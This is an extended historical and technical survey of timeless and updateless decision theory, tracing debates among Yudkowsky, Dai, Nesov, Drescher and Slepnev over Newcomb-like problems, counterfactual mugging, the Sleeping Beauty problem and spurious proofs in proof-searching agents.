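TDT departs far from ordinary reasoning in the hitchhiker case, where an agent that can see it has reached town still counts its own death as a consequence of not paying. *On Functional Decision Theory* criticizes the same kind of reasoning with a blackmail case, in which a victim who has already been threatened tries to avoid the threat by refusing to pay.

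### Does the graph settle the argument?

One reader asked whether Yudkowsky had assumed the answer he wanted by letting a change to one instance of a computation change all the others. He replied with the calculator example. In the problem, your choice and the predictor's earlier act are correlated, neither causes the other, and inspecting your source code doesn't remove the correlation. The rules for causal graphs then require an unobserved common cause, and the only candidate he saw was the result of your computation.

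This is a good argument for including the node in the graph, but it doesn't show that you should treat your choice as an intervention on that node. A causal theorist can accept the whole graph, use it to predict other people, and still treat their own choice as an intervention on the physical act. Yudkowsky conceded in the manuscript that using his diagrams doesn't commit anyone to his decision procedure. He also conceded that the dispute can't be tested directly, because the theories disagree about the results of choices that nobody makes.

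He did have an argument for cutting at the computation. A causal agent, which cuts at the act, imagines a world in which it takes one box while its copy takes two, although both run the same computation. This is like imagining that 678 × 987 is 669,186 on one planet and 669,168 on another. A timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds, because it considers several results for a computation that has only one. But it doesn't yet know which of these worlds are impossible, whereas the causal agent's world is visibly inconsistent from the start.

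The causal theorist can answer that one could test what an act brings about by having an outside force, which the predictor didn't foresee, press the button. On that test, pressing "both" always gains $1,000. Yudkowsky preferred a test in which the agent tries the other choice once. A timeless agent's predictions pass this test, since an agent who decides to take one box just this time will find the million. The two tests measure different things, and the graph doesn't show which one matters for a decision, so Yudkowsky again had to appeal to winnings.

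### The guarantee

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky claimed that timeless decision theory (TDT) is reflectively consistent on problems where an agent's payoff depends on the type of decision it makes but not otherwise on the algorithm that produces the decision. On such problems, an agent using TDT would not want to replace it.

In the manuscript, Yudkowsky called these problems *decision-determined*. Their rules may depend on what you choose in a decision you actually face, and may take effect before or after you act. They may not depend on your genes, your name or your way of thinking. In the narrower class of *action-determined* problems, the rules may depend only on what you have already done. Yudkowsky argued that nothing outperforms CDT on action-determined problems, and that CDT goes wrong when a choice has effects through someone's forecast of it. Nozick's original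 version of Newcomb's problem was not decision-determined, because his predictor left the box empty if it expected you to decide by tossing a coin.

Yudkowsky described an agent called Gloria to show that the wider class, decision-determined problems, has a best strategy. Gloria knows the payoff for each type of decision in a given problem and makes the decision with the highest payoff. By construction, no one can systematically beat her on a decision-determined problem. But Gloria starts with a correct table of payoffs, while a real agent has to derive that table from a causal graph. The guarantee for TDT therefore depends on drawing the right graph, and Yudkowsky gave no general method for drawing it. He thought working out the causal structure of reality was as hard as building a full AI. He estimated that TDT, correctly set up, solved 95 per cent of the published problems he had seen,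 but he left the detailed demonstrations out of his summary.

### Problems it couldn't solve

Yudkowsky's July post had already listed three kinds of failure. One was counterfactual mugging. In that problem the agent has learned the result of a coin toss, which its decision doesn't affect, so the reasoning that saves the hitchhiker doesn't apply.

Another problem came from the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents must divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each and leave the other four with nothing. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each, which is better for all six in the new majority. Any division can be overturned, because the four agents with the largest shares always hold at least two fifths of the pie, and the other six can outvote them and share it. Yudkowsky didn't know what ideal agents should do. A commenter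 pointed out that economists had studied such questions for years under the name social choice theory.

The third failure concerned agents whose strategies depend on each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two timeless agents, each can expect the other to reason as it does, so both cooperate. Without that symmetry, the first agent must work out what the second will do if it predicts a given strategy from the first, while the second works out the same about the first. Yudkowsky had no general way to stop the regress. One commenter concluded from this that if an agent may assume the other will mirror its reasoning, it doesn't need timeless decision theory to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma.

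A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* then gave a numerical example in which TDT does worse than CDT. A trustworthy host has built two AIs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. One's goal is paperclips and the other's is staples. You submit a third AI, and the host shows its source code to the other two. The host then picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, with each player's identity hidden from the other. If both cooperate, each gets 5. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

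Suppose you submit a program that runs CDT. Each of the host's AIs reasons that its opponent is equally likely to be the other timeless AI or your program. If it cooperates, the timeless AI will cooperate and your program will defect, for an average of 2.5. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1. So it cooperates, and if your program is picked, it defects and earns 6. If you submit a program that runs TDT, everyone cooperates and your program earns 5. You do better by submitting CDT, whichever theory you use yourself.

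The commenter added that if you had to play in person and could rewrite yourself, you would stop using TDT, which would make the theory reflectively inconsistent. Yudkowsky objected that a timeless agent with a reason to rewrite itself as a defector should simply defect. The reply was that the host's AIs read your code, so the rewrite also makes you look to them just like a player that had used CDT all along.

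Yudkowsky's main defence was that the guarantee does not cover this game. The host's AIs respond both to what a player decides and to how that decision depends on theirs, so two algorithms can receive different payoffs for the same move. On this defence the guarantee still holds but is less useful, because one of the group's main reasons for wanting a new decision theory was to handle AIs that read one another's code.

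Yudkowsky also suggested that the host's AIs might refuse to be exploited. If they always defected when you submitted CDT, your program would earn 1, so you would prefer to submit TDT and earn 5. But by following through, they would also earn only 1, instead of the average of 2.5 they would get by cooperating. Whether they should adopt such a policy depends on which side's reasoning counts as coming first, which Yudkowsky considered an open problem. He thought an agent whose reasoning few others share might sometimes get away with defecting, but it couldn't arrange this by adding random noise to its decisions, because others would have the same idea. He said he would not try any such trick in real life with his understanding at the time.

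Drescher raised a further difficulty on 4 February 2010 in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). He started from the instruction that an agent should treat its choice as determining the result of its own computation and of any other computation that depends on it. To follow this, the agent needs to know when one computation depends on another. A test that finds dependence whenever supposing a result for the first computation lets the agent infer the result of the second counts too many computations as dependent.

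In an invented case that shows the problem, you have bet that a certain remote digit of pi is even. Someone who has calculated the digit and predicts you perfectly sends you a letter asking for $1. She sends it only if the digit is even and you would pay, or if the digit is odd and you wouldn't. When the letter arrives, you can infer that if you pay, the digit is even and you have won the bet. An agent that mistook this inference for control over the digit would pay. But your choice has no influence on pi. Payers and refusers both win the bet half the time, and payers also lose $1 whenever the digit is even, which leaves them fifty cents worse off on average. The graph should therefore have no arrow from your decision to the digit, but the theory has no rule that excludes it. Yudkowsky's own summary listed computations that depend on other computations among the theory's gaps.

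### Drescher's metacircular theory

In August 2009 Drescher had proposed what he called metacircular decision theory. He observed that whenever an agent imagines taking an action, it must hold some facts fixed and let others vary. CDT holds fixed everything the action doesn't cause, while EDT lets vary everything the action is evidence about. Drescher wanted the agent to choose which facts to leave out of its reasoning. It would pick the set that led to the best result when used to evaluate its actions, and repeat the process until the choice stopped changing.

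In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky objected that the agent first needs some standard of "the best result", and that different starting theories may lead to different final policies. An agent that starts with CDT, for example, can permanently adopt the mixed policy described earlier, under which it takes one box only if the predictor examined it after the rewrite. Yudkowsky concluded that Drescher had found a way to test whether a decision theory approves of itself, but had not yet found a decision theory.

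Drescher largely agreed. He described his own proposal as hastily specified and too simple to be correct, and called TDT more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own. He also suggested describing TDT in terms of one physical agent rather than an abstract computation with several bodies. You would ask what would be true if you acted in a certain way, counting everything downstream of the computation that you share with others. He thought this would make it easier to compare TDT with its rivals, and to persuade people, who aren't hardwired to use it. A LessWrong member later reported that Drescher had come to regard both the metacircular theory and the one in *Good and Real* as inadequate and was rethinking the subject.

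### The manuscript and its successor

The Singularity Institute released Yudkowsky's account of timeless decision theory in 2010. He spends most of its more than one hundred pages arguing for the theory rather than stating it. He describes the decision procedure in words and puts off the formal version, to which he wanted to add steps based on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, roughly the requirement that an act should still look best once you have decided on it. The formal version never appears. The manuscript also doesn't explain how to assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations, though Yudkowsky wrote that asking a human mathematician would do for the time being.

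One reader gave up on Yudkowsky's manuscript after about 25 pages, puzzled that it described how four of Yudkowsky's friends had answered a question about ice cream. He skipped to the chapter on the decision procedure, found no equations, and turned to the conclusion. In an early copy, that section contained only a note that the manuscript was cut off at that point. A later copy removed the note and completed the bibliography. Other readers defended the prose, arguing that symbols alone would have been nearly unreadable.

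Nesov objected on more technical grounds. He held that any interesting graph of how computations affect one another may need redrawing whenever the agent proves something new, so an agent that relies on such a graph while still reasoning could easily go wrong. He also denied that TDT was a stopping point for a self-modifying AI. A causal or evidential agent might well improve itself by moving towards TDT, but that doesn't show that it would stay there.

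The institute knew that the work hadn't reached philosophers in a form they would accept. It offered R. A. Briggs $20,000 to write up its results in the style of academic philosophy. Briggs was a philosopher with two decision theory papers in the *Philosopher's Annual*, a yearly anthology of selected articles. The job proved too much work even for Briggs, and no one on the institute's staff had both the skill and the time to do it.

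Yudkowsky and Soares eventually wrote the philosophical account themselves, in a 2017 paper that replaced TDT with functional decision theory (FDT). Like TDT, FDT intervenes on the output of the agent's own computation. Like Dai's theory, it doesn't first rule out possibilities that conflict with what the agent has observed. Its formula requires a graph of which facts depend on which computations as an input, so how an agent should construct that graph remained an open question.

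## Updateless decision theory, 2009–2010

On 19 March 2009, Nesov posted a puzzle that Yudkowsky listed four months later among the problems TDT couldn't solve. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), Omega, an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin and got tails, and asks you for $100. It adds that on heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails.

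Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950,

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. But you hear about the game only after the toss. Once you update on tails, the probability of heads is zero, and all that remains of the sum is a loss of $100.

Nesov ruled out the obvious ways to avoid the dilemma. You can't precommit, for example by signing a contract that fines you $1,000 for refusing, because you didn't know about the game in time. You will never meet Omega again. The coin also lands tails in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse, so you can't tell yourself that another real version of you is collecting the $10,000. Nesov then asked whether paying is an example of winning, and noted that the slogan about winning could equally be read as advice to refuse. According to LessWrong's entry on the puzzle, Yudkowsky thought most people would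 pay if Omega were a familiar part of the world that regularly made such offers.

A commenter suggested an everyday counterpart. Two lottery tickets are left at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would feel they owe Bob $100. But others pointed out that you have a continuing friendship with Bob, and that he might have handed over the winnings even if you were someone who wouldn't have repaid him for a losing ticket.

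An agent that updates and then maximises expected utility refuses to pay Omega, but earlier it would have wanted to be an agent that pays. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency. When the preference changes depends on the theory. A causal agent would agree to bind itself only until the predictor examines it, as in Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent would agree until it learns how the coin landed. A timeless agent also refuses after tails. Any of these agents that can edit its own code and expects games like this has a reason to replace its decision procedure. Each such edit could introduce a mistake, so a designer would prefer an agent that pays without first rewriting itself.

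### Dai's world-programs

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on 13 August 2009, describes an agent with source code S, an input X (its memories and sensory data) and an output Y (its decision). Dai asked what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than something else. Any program that runs S on X as a subroutine will receive Y. If another program S′ always gives the same output as S, it follows logically that S′ also returns Y on X, even within a program that never runs S.

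Dai treated the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program that is, so its designers give it a list of candidates P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U over the ways they might all run. Let E be one complete set of histories, with one history for each program. For each possible output Y, a "mathematical intuition" module estimates the probability P_Y(E) that the programs would run in that way if S returned Y. The agent returns the output with the highest value of

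Σ P_Y(E) × U(E).

At no point does the agent discard worlds that conflict with what it has seen, which is why the theory became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai modelled counterfactual mugging as a short program that starts the agent with $100. With the coin labelled as in Nesov's version, it works like this:

- On tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100".
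- On heads, it runs Omega's prediction procedure to find out what S would return on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100".

Suppose the agent has received the input "tails". If it returns "give $100", it ends with nothing in the tails run and $10,100 in the heads run, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both. The difference is Nesov's $4,950, so the agent pays. If Omega is imperfect but predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability *r*, paying is still better whenever *r* is above 0.505.

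Dai used an urn example to show that an agent that never updates can still learn. The urn holds five red and five white balls, which someone draws without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The agent chooses its answers to maximize its expected score over all possible runs, but the answer it gives after two reds affects the score only in runs that began with two reds. The next ball is red in three eighths of those runs, so the best answer is 3/8, the same as Bayesian updating would give.

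Dai listed large gaps in the theory. Nobody knew how to build the mathematical intuition module, which would require a theory of logical uncertainty, or how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. The use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty was also a placeholder. Dai nonetheless suggested an ambitious default, in which the agent would have preferences over all mathematical structures, in case everything that exists mathematically also exists physically.

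### Choosing the whole policy

In February 2010 Dai found a problem on which the first version of his theory, now called UDT1, could fail. Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

UDT1 picks the best output for the input it has received, so copy 1 has to work out what choosing A implies about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and every option is worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then A and B both look worth $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, and they get nothing.

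Dai's repair, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete policies. There are four here:

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
| 4 | B | A | $10 |

Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie between policies 3 and 4 in the same way. If they settle on policy 3, copy 1 looks up its number and chooses A, and copy 2 chooses B.

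McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this out formally. Let *f* be a policy, and let M(*f*, E) be the probability that the world-programs would run as E if the agent carried out *f*. The value of the policy is

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible E. The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest value and, on receiving X, returns *f*\*(X). It can do the whole calculation before it receives any input. The price is the number of policies, which grows very quickly. With two possible outputs, an agent that might receive ten different inputs has 1,024 policies to compare, and one that might receive a hundred has about 10^30.

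Some readers denied that UDT1 had a bug. They argued that an agent would act correctly on either number if its mathematical intuition module started with the assumption that copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. Others called this cheating because it puts the answer into the module by hand. Dai concluded from the example that if reasoning about correlations between decisions could fail even when one agent was coordinating with itself, it probably couldn't secure fair outcomes among agents with different code and goals. He thought the group might have to specify directly how such agents should merge their preferences.

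### UDT and TDT compared

Both theories count a decision's effects wherever the agent's computation runs, but they differ in what the agent takes as given while it chooses.

| | TDT | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent chooses | An action for its present situation | A policy for every situation |
| What it takes as given | What it has observed | Only its starting beliefs |
| How it works out consequences | Surgery on a causal graph | Supposing that its program carries out the policy, and inferring what follows |
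| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box |
| Parfit's Hitchhiker | Pays | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Pays |

An agent that follows timeless decision theory pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but refuses to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. Its computation influences the driver's prediction but not the coin, which the agent already knows landed tails.

Dai described his approach as closer to evidential decision theory. The agent provisionally takes as an axiom that its program is equivalent to a certain policy, then recalculates everything else. He asked what TDT gained from causal graphs. One answer was that the graphs stop an agent from treating a mere correlation as an effect of its choice. Another commenter suspected that the difference might disappear once an agent stopped updating.

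Nesov thought that a timeless agent would want to become more like an updateless one, but he called updatelessness as a general idea rather vacuous, because it achieves reflective consistency "pretty much by definition". An agent that already does whatever it would have bound itself to do at the outset has nothing to gain by binding itself. This leaves open what the agent should value and how it could find the best policy. Yudkowsky thought that Dai's version had more content, because its agent could work out the right action on the spot without anyone fixing a strategy once and for all. But that content depends heavily on the mathematical intuition module, which Dai had left as a black box.

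UDT also resembles Meacham's rule, but it takes into account a policy's logical effects on predictors and copies of the agent. A UDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem even if the predictor acted before the agent existed.

### Copies, observers and a forgetful driver

Under *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai, 2012), Dai wrote that he had started in 1997, when he had no interest in AI, by wondering how people would handle probabilities once someone could copy minds. His list includes Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but also how to choose if all possible worlds exist, how something like AIXI could care about the outside world and not just its sensory inputs, and how something like a Gödel machine could make reasonable decisions that depend on an unsettled mathematical question. His 2006 message, *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, had already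 listed the steps of an ideal decision: the decision-maker identifies the mathematical structure that corresponds to itself, finds the larger structures that contain it, decides which of those it cares about, and deduces what each option would lead to in them.

The 2012 list includes the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should assign tails a probability of one half or two thirds.

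An updateless Beauty can place bets without deciding how probable tails is when she wakes. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket for *x* dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. A policy of buying loses *x* on heads and gains 2(1 − *x*) on tails, because she buys twice. Its average value is 1 − 1.5*x*, so she should buy if *x* is below two thirds. If the experimenters honour only one ticket per experiment, the average value is 0.5 − *x*, and she should buy only if *x* is below one half. Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, put the idea boldly in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), writing that Beauty can act as if there were no fact about which day it is until she learns it, and treat herself as being all her copies at once.

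Dai applied the same method to cosmology. Suppose that two theories are equally plausible, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. On some views, you should become almost certain of that theory merely because you exist. An updateless agent still gives each theory a probability of one half, but its program runs about a trillion times as often in the crowded universe, so a decision there may have a trillion times the consequences. How much that matters depends on whether the agent cares about all those people or only some of them. Dai said that UDT turns problems about observers into ethical problems. One critic on LessWrong objected that this avoided the difficulty, because someone who went through many observer-copying experiments would see definite frequencies, and UDT didn't predict them.

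The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised the absent-minded driver in 1997. A driver will pass two identical exits and can't remember at either one whether he has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff when he plans the trip is

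4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

The trouble begins at an exit. Suppose he thinks that this is the first exit with probability α. He then values continuing with probability *p* at

α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*p*),

and, unless α is 1, the best *p* is no longer 2/3. He seems to have a reason to abandon his plan without learning anything he hadn't expected. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, answered that planning and acting do involve different considerations but that there is no inconsistency. They defined a separate standard for choices made at an exit, which the planned 2/3 also meets.

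In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (Dai, 2009), Dai asked why the paper of the same title didn't simply tell the driver to remember or recalculate his plan and carry it out, as an updateless agent would. He guessed that the paper was meant to find advice for humans, without considering an AI that could adopt any decision theory. He also noted that the simple answer never uses the probability of being at the first exit, which intuitively ought to matter.

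One commenter tried to put it back. The driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on a fraction *p* of trips, so α should be 1/(1 + *p*). The formula then becomes (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest at about *p* = 0.53. The commenter rejected this result because it counts a trip twice if the driver reaches both exits, although each trip pays only once. A driver who follows it earns about 1.28 per trip, less than the planner's 1.33. Philosophers have not settled the question. Milano and Perea later defended continuing with probability 0.53, arguing that only this choice protects an updating driver from a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

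### Paying for a world that isn't actual

Most people who refuse Omega do so because the $10,000 belongs to a world they know isn't real. Slepnev answered that an updateless agent doesn't treat the tails world as special. It gives both worlds fixed weights and considers the consequences of its decision in each. That describes the agent accurately, but it doesn't give someone who cares only about what actually happens a reason to pay.

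A symmetrical version of the game offers a better argument. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while someone who always refuses gains nothing. In Nesov's game, by contrast, half of all payers end up $100 poorer. But a timeless agent would also pay in the symmetrical game, because it would notice that its two decisions are nearly identical and will probably match.

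The reasoning is easier to accept when the loss is rare. LessWrong's article gives the example of Alice, who says she will beat up anyone who steals from her. If Bob steals something small, retaliating would only add to her loss, so under standard game theory she should let it go. Suppose she loses 1 unit from the theft and another 20 from retaliating, and people always steal from her if she is forgiving. Then a policy of retaliating is better as long as fewer than one person in 21 steals from her anyway. Alice benefits from her policy in the actual world on most days, whereas a person who meets Omega only once, after the coin has landed tails, never benefits from a policy of paying.

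The article also mentions another reason to pay. Omega may make its prediction by simulating you, and you may be the simulation. If you take that possibility seriously, even causal and evidential reasoning can favor paying, because your answer may be what earns the money. But this depends on how Omega works, since it might instead predict your choice by a proof about your program, which would involve no simulated person who could be you.

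Other critics reject the demand for consistency over time. DiGiovanni argues in *Against dynamic consistency* that a person at different times is not a single decision-maker, so your present self has no duty to carry out what an earlier self would have wanted. Many philosophers seem to take a similar view of belief. Schwarz reports in *Dynamic rationality* (2025) that most of those he talked to think rational beliefs should fit your present evidence, and that past beliefs matter only as part of that evidence. Schwarz finds this extremely implausible. If this view is right, an agent that changes its mind after tails has not been irrational, but a designer who expects it to meet Omega would still have a reason to build it differently.

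### Where the starting beliefs come from

An updateless agent never stops depending on its starting beliefs, or prior. One of the first commenters on Nesov's post showed why this matters by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who *wouldn't* have paid Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise play Omega's game, a policy of paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × *p*, so you should pay only if *p* is below about one third.

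Nesov's defenders replied that the puzzle says you have met Omega, and nothing suggests that No-mega exists. But an updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega just because it has met Omega. If it initially gave No-mega a probability of 0.4, it will refuse Omega even when Omega has appeared and No-mega has not. Its policy can depend on which of them it meets, but it still weighs the policy's consequences by its original probabilities.

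Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, developed this into a general objection. If a prior doesn't reflect reality, an agent that never revises it may act on mistaken beliefs forever. He also asked how far back the agent should go, and the updateless theorists he had talked to for a week didn't agree on an answer. The most thorough answer is the earliest possible moment, even before the agent existed, since others may have studied its design when they decided whether to build it. The agent would then have to choose knowing only what it could learn about the universe by pure reason. A later starting point gives it better information, but then it refuses to pay any Omega who tossed the coin and announced the result before that point.

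Wyeth preferred an agent that chooses policies by evidential reasoning and uses everything it currently knows. It would do well on the Newcomb-like problems it could anticipate. He conceded that if such an agent could rewrite itself freely, it might do so moments after it started running, when it would know little more than an updateless agent assumes.

### Learning mathematics

The agent may also learn facts that were never a matter of chance. Suppose Omega uses a remote digit of pi instead of the coin, asks for $100 if the digit is even, and would have paid $10,000 if it were odd. Before anyone calculates the digit, a policy of paying looks worth $4,950. An agent that calculates the digit and finds it even knows that it could never have been odd, and would have to disregard that result to keep paying.

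Wyeth thought Dai's theory required an agent not to update on logical facts, and objected that such an agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. But in a 2023 comment under Slepnev's post, Dai wrote that UDT1.1 does update on logical facts. Wyeth's objection therefore applies to proposed extensions of the theory, not to the version Dai had published.

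The theory as published has the opposite weakness. Slepnev described a game in which two players each write down a sum of money. If the total is at most $10, each gets the sum they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. Two superintelligences could presumably settle on $5 each. But a human playing against a superintelligence can write $9, knowing that it will predict the human's choice, take that as given and settle for $1. In April 2010 Drescher put a problem with a similar structure, "agent simulates predictor", to the private mailing list. An agent that treated the opponent's move as still open might avoid this loss, and in 2011 Dai proposed a version of the theory along these lines, called UDT2. He later called being updateless about logic the seemingly obvious remedy, but said nobody knew how to do it without causing other problems.

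### Dai's verdict in 2023

By September 2023 Dai was unsure whether UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023), he suggested that MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers by presenting this line of work as a set of new puzzles rather than a clear advance. He listed seven problems that he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would solve, before he mostly stopped working on decision theory.

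One problem for UDT concerns selfishness. Suppose that you care only about yourself and someone is about to copy you. Before the copying, you have a reason to want both future copies to do well, but afterwards each copy cares only about itself. You would therefore want to change your values in advance. UDT avoids this inconsistency by assuming that the agent has preferences about how whole worlds run, with no special place for "me". Human preferences don't seem to work that way, and UDT doesn't tell humans what to do about it. Humans also lack access to their own source code, which the theory relies on to work out how one decision bears on another.

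In the 2023 comment, Dai also gave an evolutionary version of the game in which a single CDT program outscores two timeless ones. A mutation turns one member of a population of timeless or updateless agents into a causal agent. Everyone knows this has happened, but not to whom, so the mutant can defect against partners who still cooperate. The mutant would be wise to avoid becoming timeless or updateless itself, or handing its decisions to an AI that is. Dai didn't think this proved UDT wrong, but he asked how we could know that we aren't in the mutant's position.

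A researcher working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only partly, replied that later progress had supported the intuition behind UDT but none of its old formal versions. The researcher considered the mutant's advantage unavoidable. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, any sensible agent swerves for a rock, so the rock beats even an ideal player. Dai answered that a rock isn't a decision theory, and that if a causal agent has good reason not to become updateless, it is hard to call UDT an advance. The researcher withdrew some claims about how such agents bargain, and Dai continued to describe most of the seven problems as wide open. In a follow-up comment, he recalled that UDT had at first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody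 yet knew how long the rest would stay unsolved.

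## The decision theory mailing list and agents that search for proofs, 2010–2012

Dai's theory relied on a "mathematical intuition module" to work out what each output would imply, but it didn't specify how the module worked. From 2010, a few people on a private mailing list tried to replace the module with a program that searches for mathematical proofs about itself. The program handled Newcomb's problem, but they found that such an agent could choose $5 over $10 without making any error in logic.

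### A small private list

The list was a Google group called decision-theory-workshop. Its name suggests that it grew out of a decision theory mini-workshop that Dai attended at the Singularity Institute in early 2010. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have published who started the list, when it began or who belonged to it. It existed by April 2010, when Drescher sent it a problem, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*.

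Drescher, Dai, Nesov and Slepnev all posted to the list. It is unclear how much Yudkowsky contributed. People joined by invitation, and one LessWrong member asked who owned the list because he had forgotten he was already on it. In May 2011 Slepnev asked LessWrong readers, in *Example decision theory problem*, whether he and the others should keep working as "a small clique". Someone replied that the clique was barely active and could go a month between emails. By May 2014 the list was dormant, according to a comment on *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI*.

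Outsiders know the list's work from what its members reposted on LessWrong and from their remarks in comment threads about ideas they had already tried. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the institute said that participants in its fellows programme were also trying to formalise and revise updateless decision theory. Slepnev, a programmer at Google, became an unpaid research associate of the institute in December 2011 and did the work outside company time. MIRI (2013) listed him, Dai and Drescher as participants in a September workshop on the foundations of decision theory.

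### Newcomb's problem as a program

In August 2010 Slepnev reposted one of his emails to the list as *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. He described a world and an agent that are both ordinary computer programs with no randomness. The program world() runs agent() as part of itself and returns a payoff. The agent can read the source code of both programs, and its task is to make the payoff as large as possible.

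For Newcomb's problem, let the output 1 mean taking only the opaque box and 2 mean taking both. The world program has three lines:

1. Put $1,000 in the transparent box.
2. Run agent(). If it returns 2, leave the opaque box empty. Otherwise put $1,000,000 in it.
3. Run agent() again. If it returns 2, pay out both boxes. Otherwise pay out only the opaque one.

Line 2 is the prediction and line 3 is the choice. They always agree because both run the same code. The agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length and collects theorems of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U". It then picks the theorem with the largest U and returns its A.

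Two such theorems are easy to prove. If agent() = 1, then line 2 fills the opaque box and line 3 pays out $1,000,000. If agent() = 2, then line 2 leaves the box empty and line 3 pays out $1,000. Neither proof depends on how the agent works. The agent compares the two payoffs and returns 1.

It is odd that this works, because the agent will in fact return 1, which makes the second theorem's premise false. In standard logic, a conditional with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so "If agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000,000,000" is also true. If the agent could prove that statement, it would take both boxes and get $1,000.

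Slepnev argued that the payoff the agent proves for the action it takes must be the real one. Suppose the agent proved two different payoffs for the same action. Together they imply that it won't take that action. It could then prove any payoff for the action, including one higher than every payoff it had found for the others, so it would take the action. But then it would have proved something false about itself, which is impossible if the proof system is sound. The agent therefore finds only one payoff per action. For the action it takes, that payoff is real because the proof's premise, that the agent takes the action, is true. The argument assumes that the search runs long enough to find these further proofs.

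Slepnev called this a workable concept of "could". The agent can examine each of its options even though it is deterministic and knows its own code. He credited the underlying ideas to Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky, and agreed that the program was completely impractical.

One commenter asked what the proof search added, since one could replace each call to agent() in the world program with a constant and see which constant gave the best outcome. Slepnev admitted that it didn't add much, except when the world contains a disguised copy of the agent. Nesov addressed this case a month later in *Controlling constant programs*. Suppose line 2 runs a different program, agent2(), that always gives the same answer as agent(). Replacing only the visible call in line 3 would make the opaque box's contents look fixed, so taking both boxes would look better. An agent that proves the two programs equivalent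 still takes one box. Nesov's agent has to discover this dependence itself, whereas timeless decision theory required someone to draw it into a causal graph by hand. He called the agent's influence on the world "ambient control" because it might operate from anywhere in the program.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Slepnev's argument rules out two payoffs for one action, but it doesn't help an agent that finds a misleading payoff and acts before finding the genuine one.

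*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) described how an agent could take a $5 note instead of a $10 note without proving anything false. The agent proves that if it takes the five, it gets $5, and that if it takes the ten, it gets $1. So it takes the five. The second conditional is true because the agent doesn't take the ten, which makes the premise false.

This shows only that the mistake would be consistent, not that any agent would make it. In March 2012 Slepnev constructed one that does, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, and credited Fallenstein with being the first to see the danger. His agent receives a proof from a separate search program. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out what to do by its own means. The search program goes through all possible proofs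 looking for a proof of this sentence, X:

*If the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most $5.*

Anyone reading the world program would reject the second half, since an agent that leaves the $5 gets $10. But Peano arithmetic (PA) proves X as follows.

1. Suppose that X has a proof. The search program will eventually find one and pass it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and takes the five.
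3. The agent gets $5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is true because its premise, that the agent doesn't take the five, is false. So X is true.
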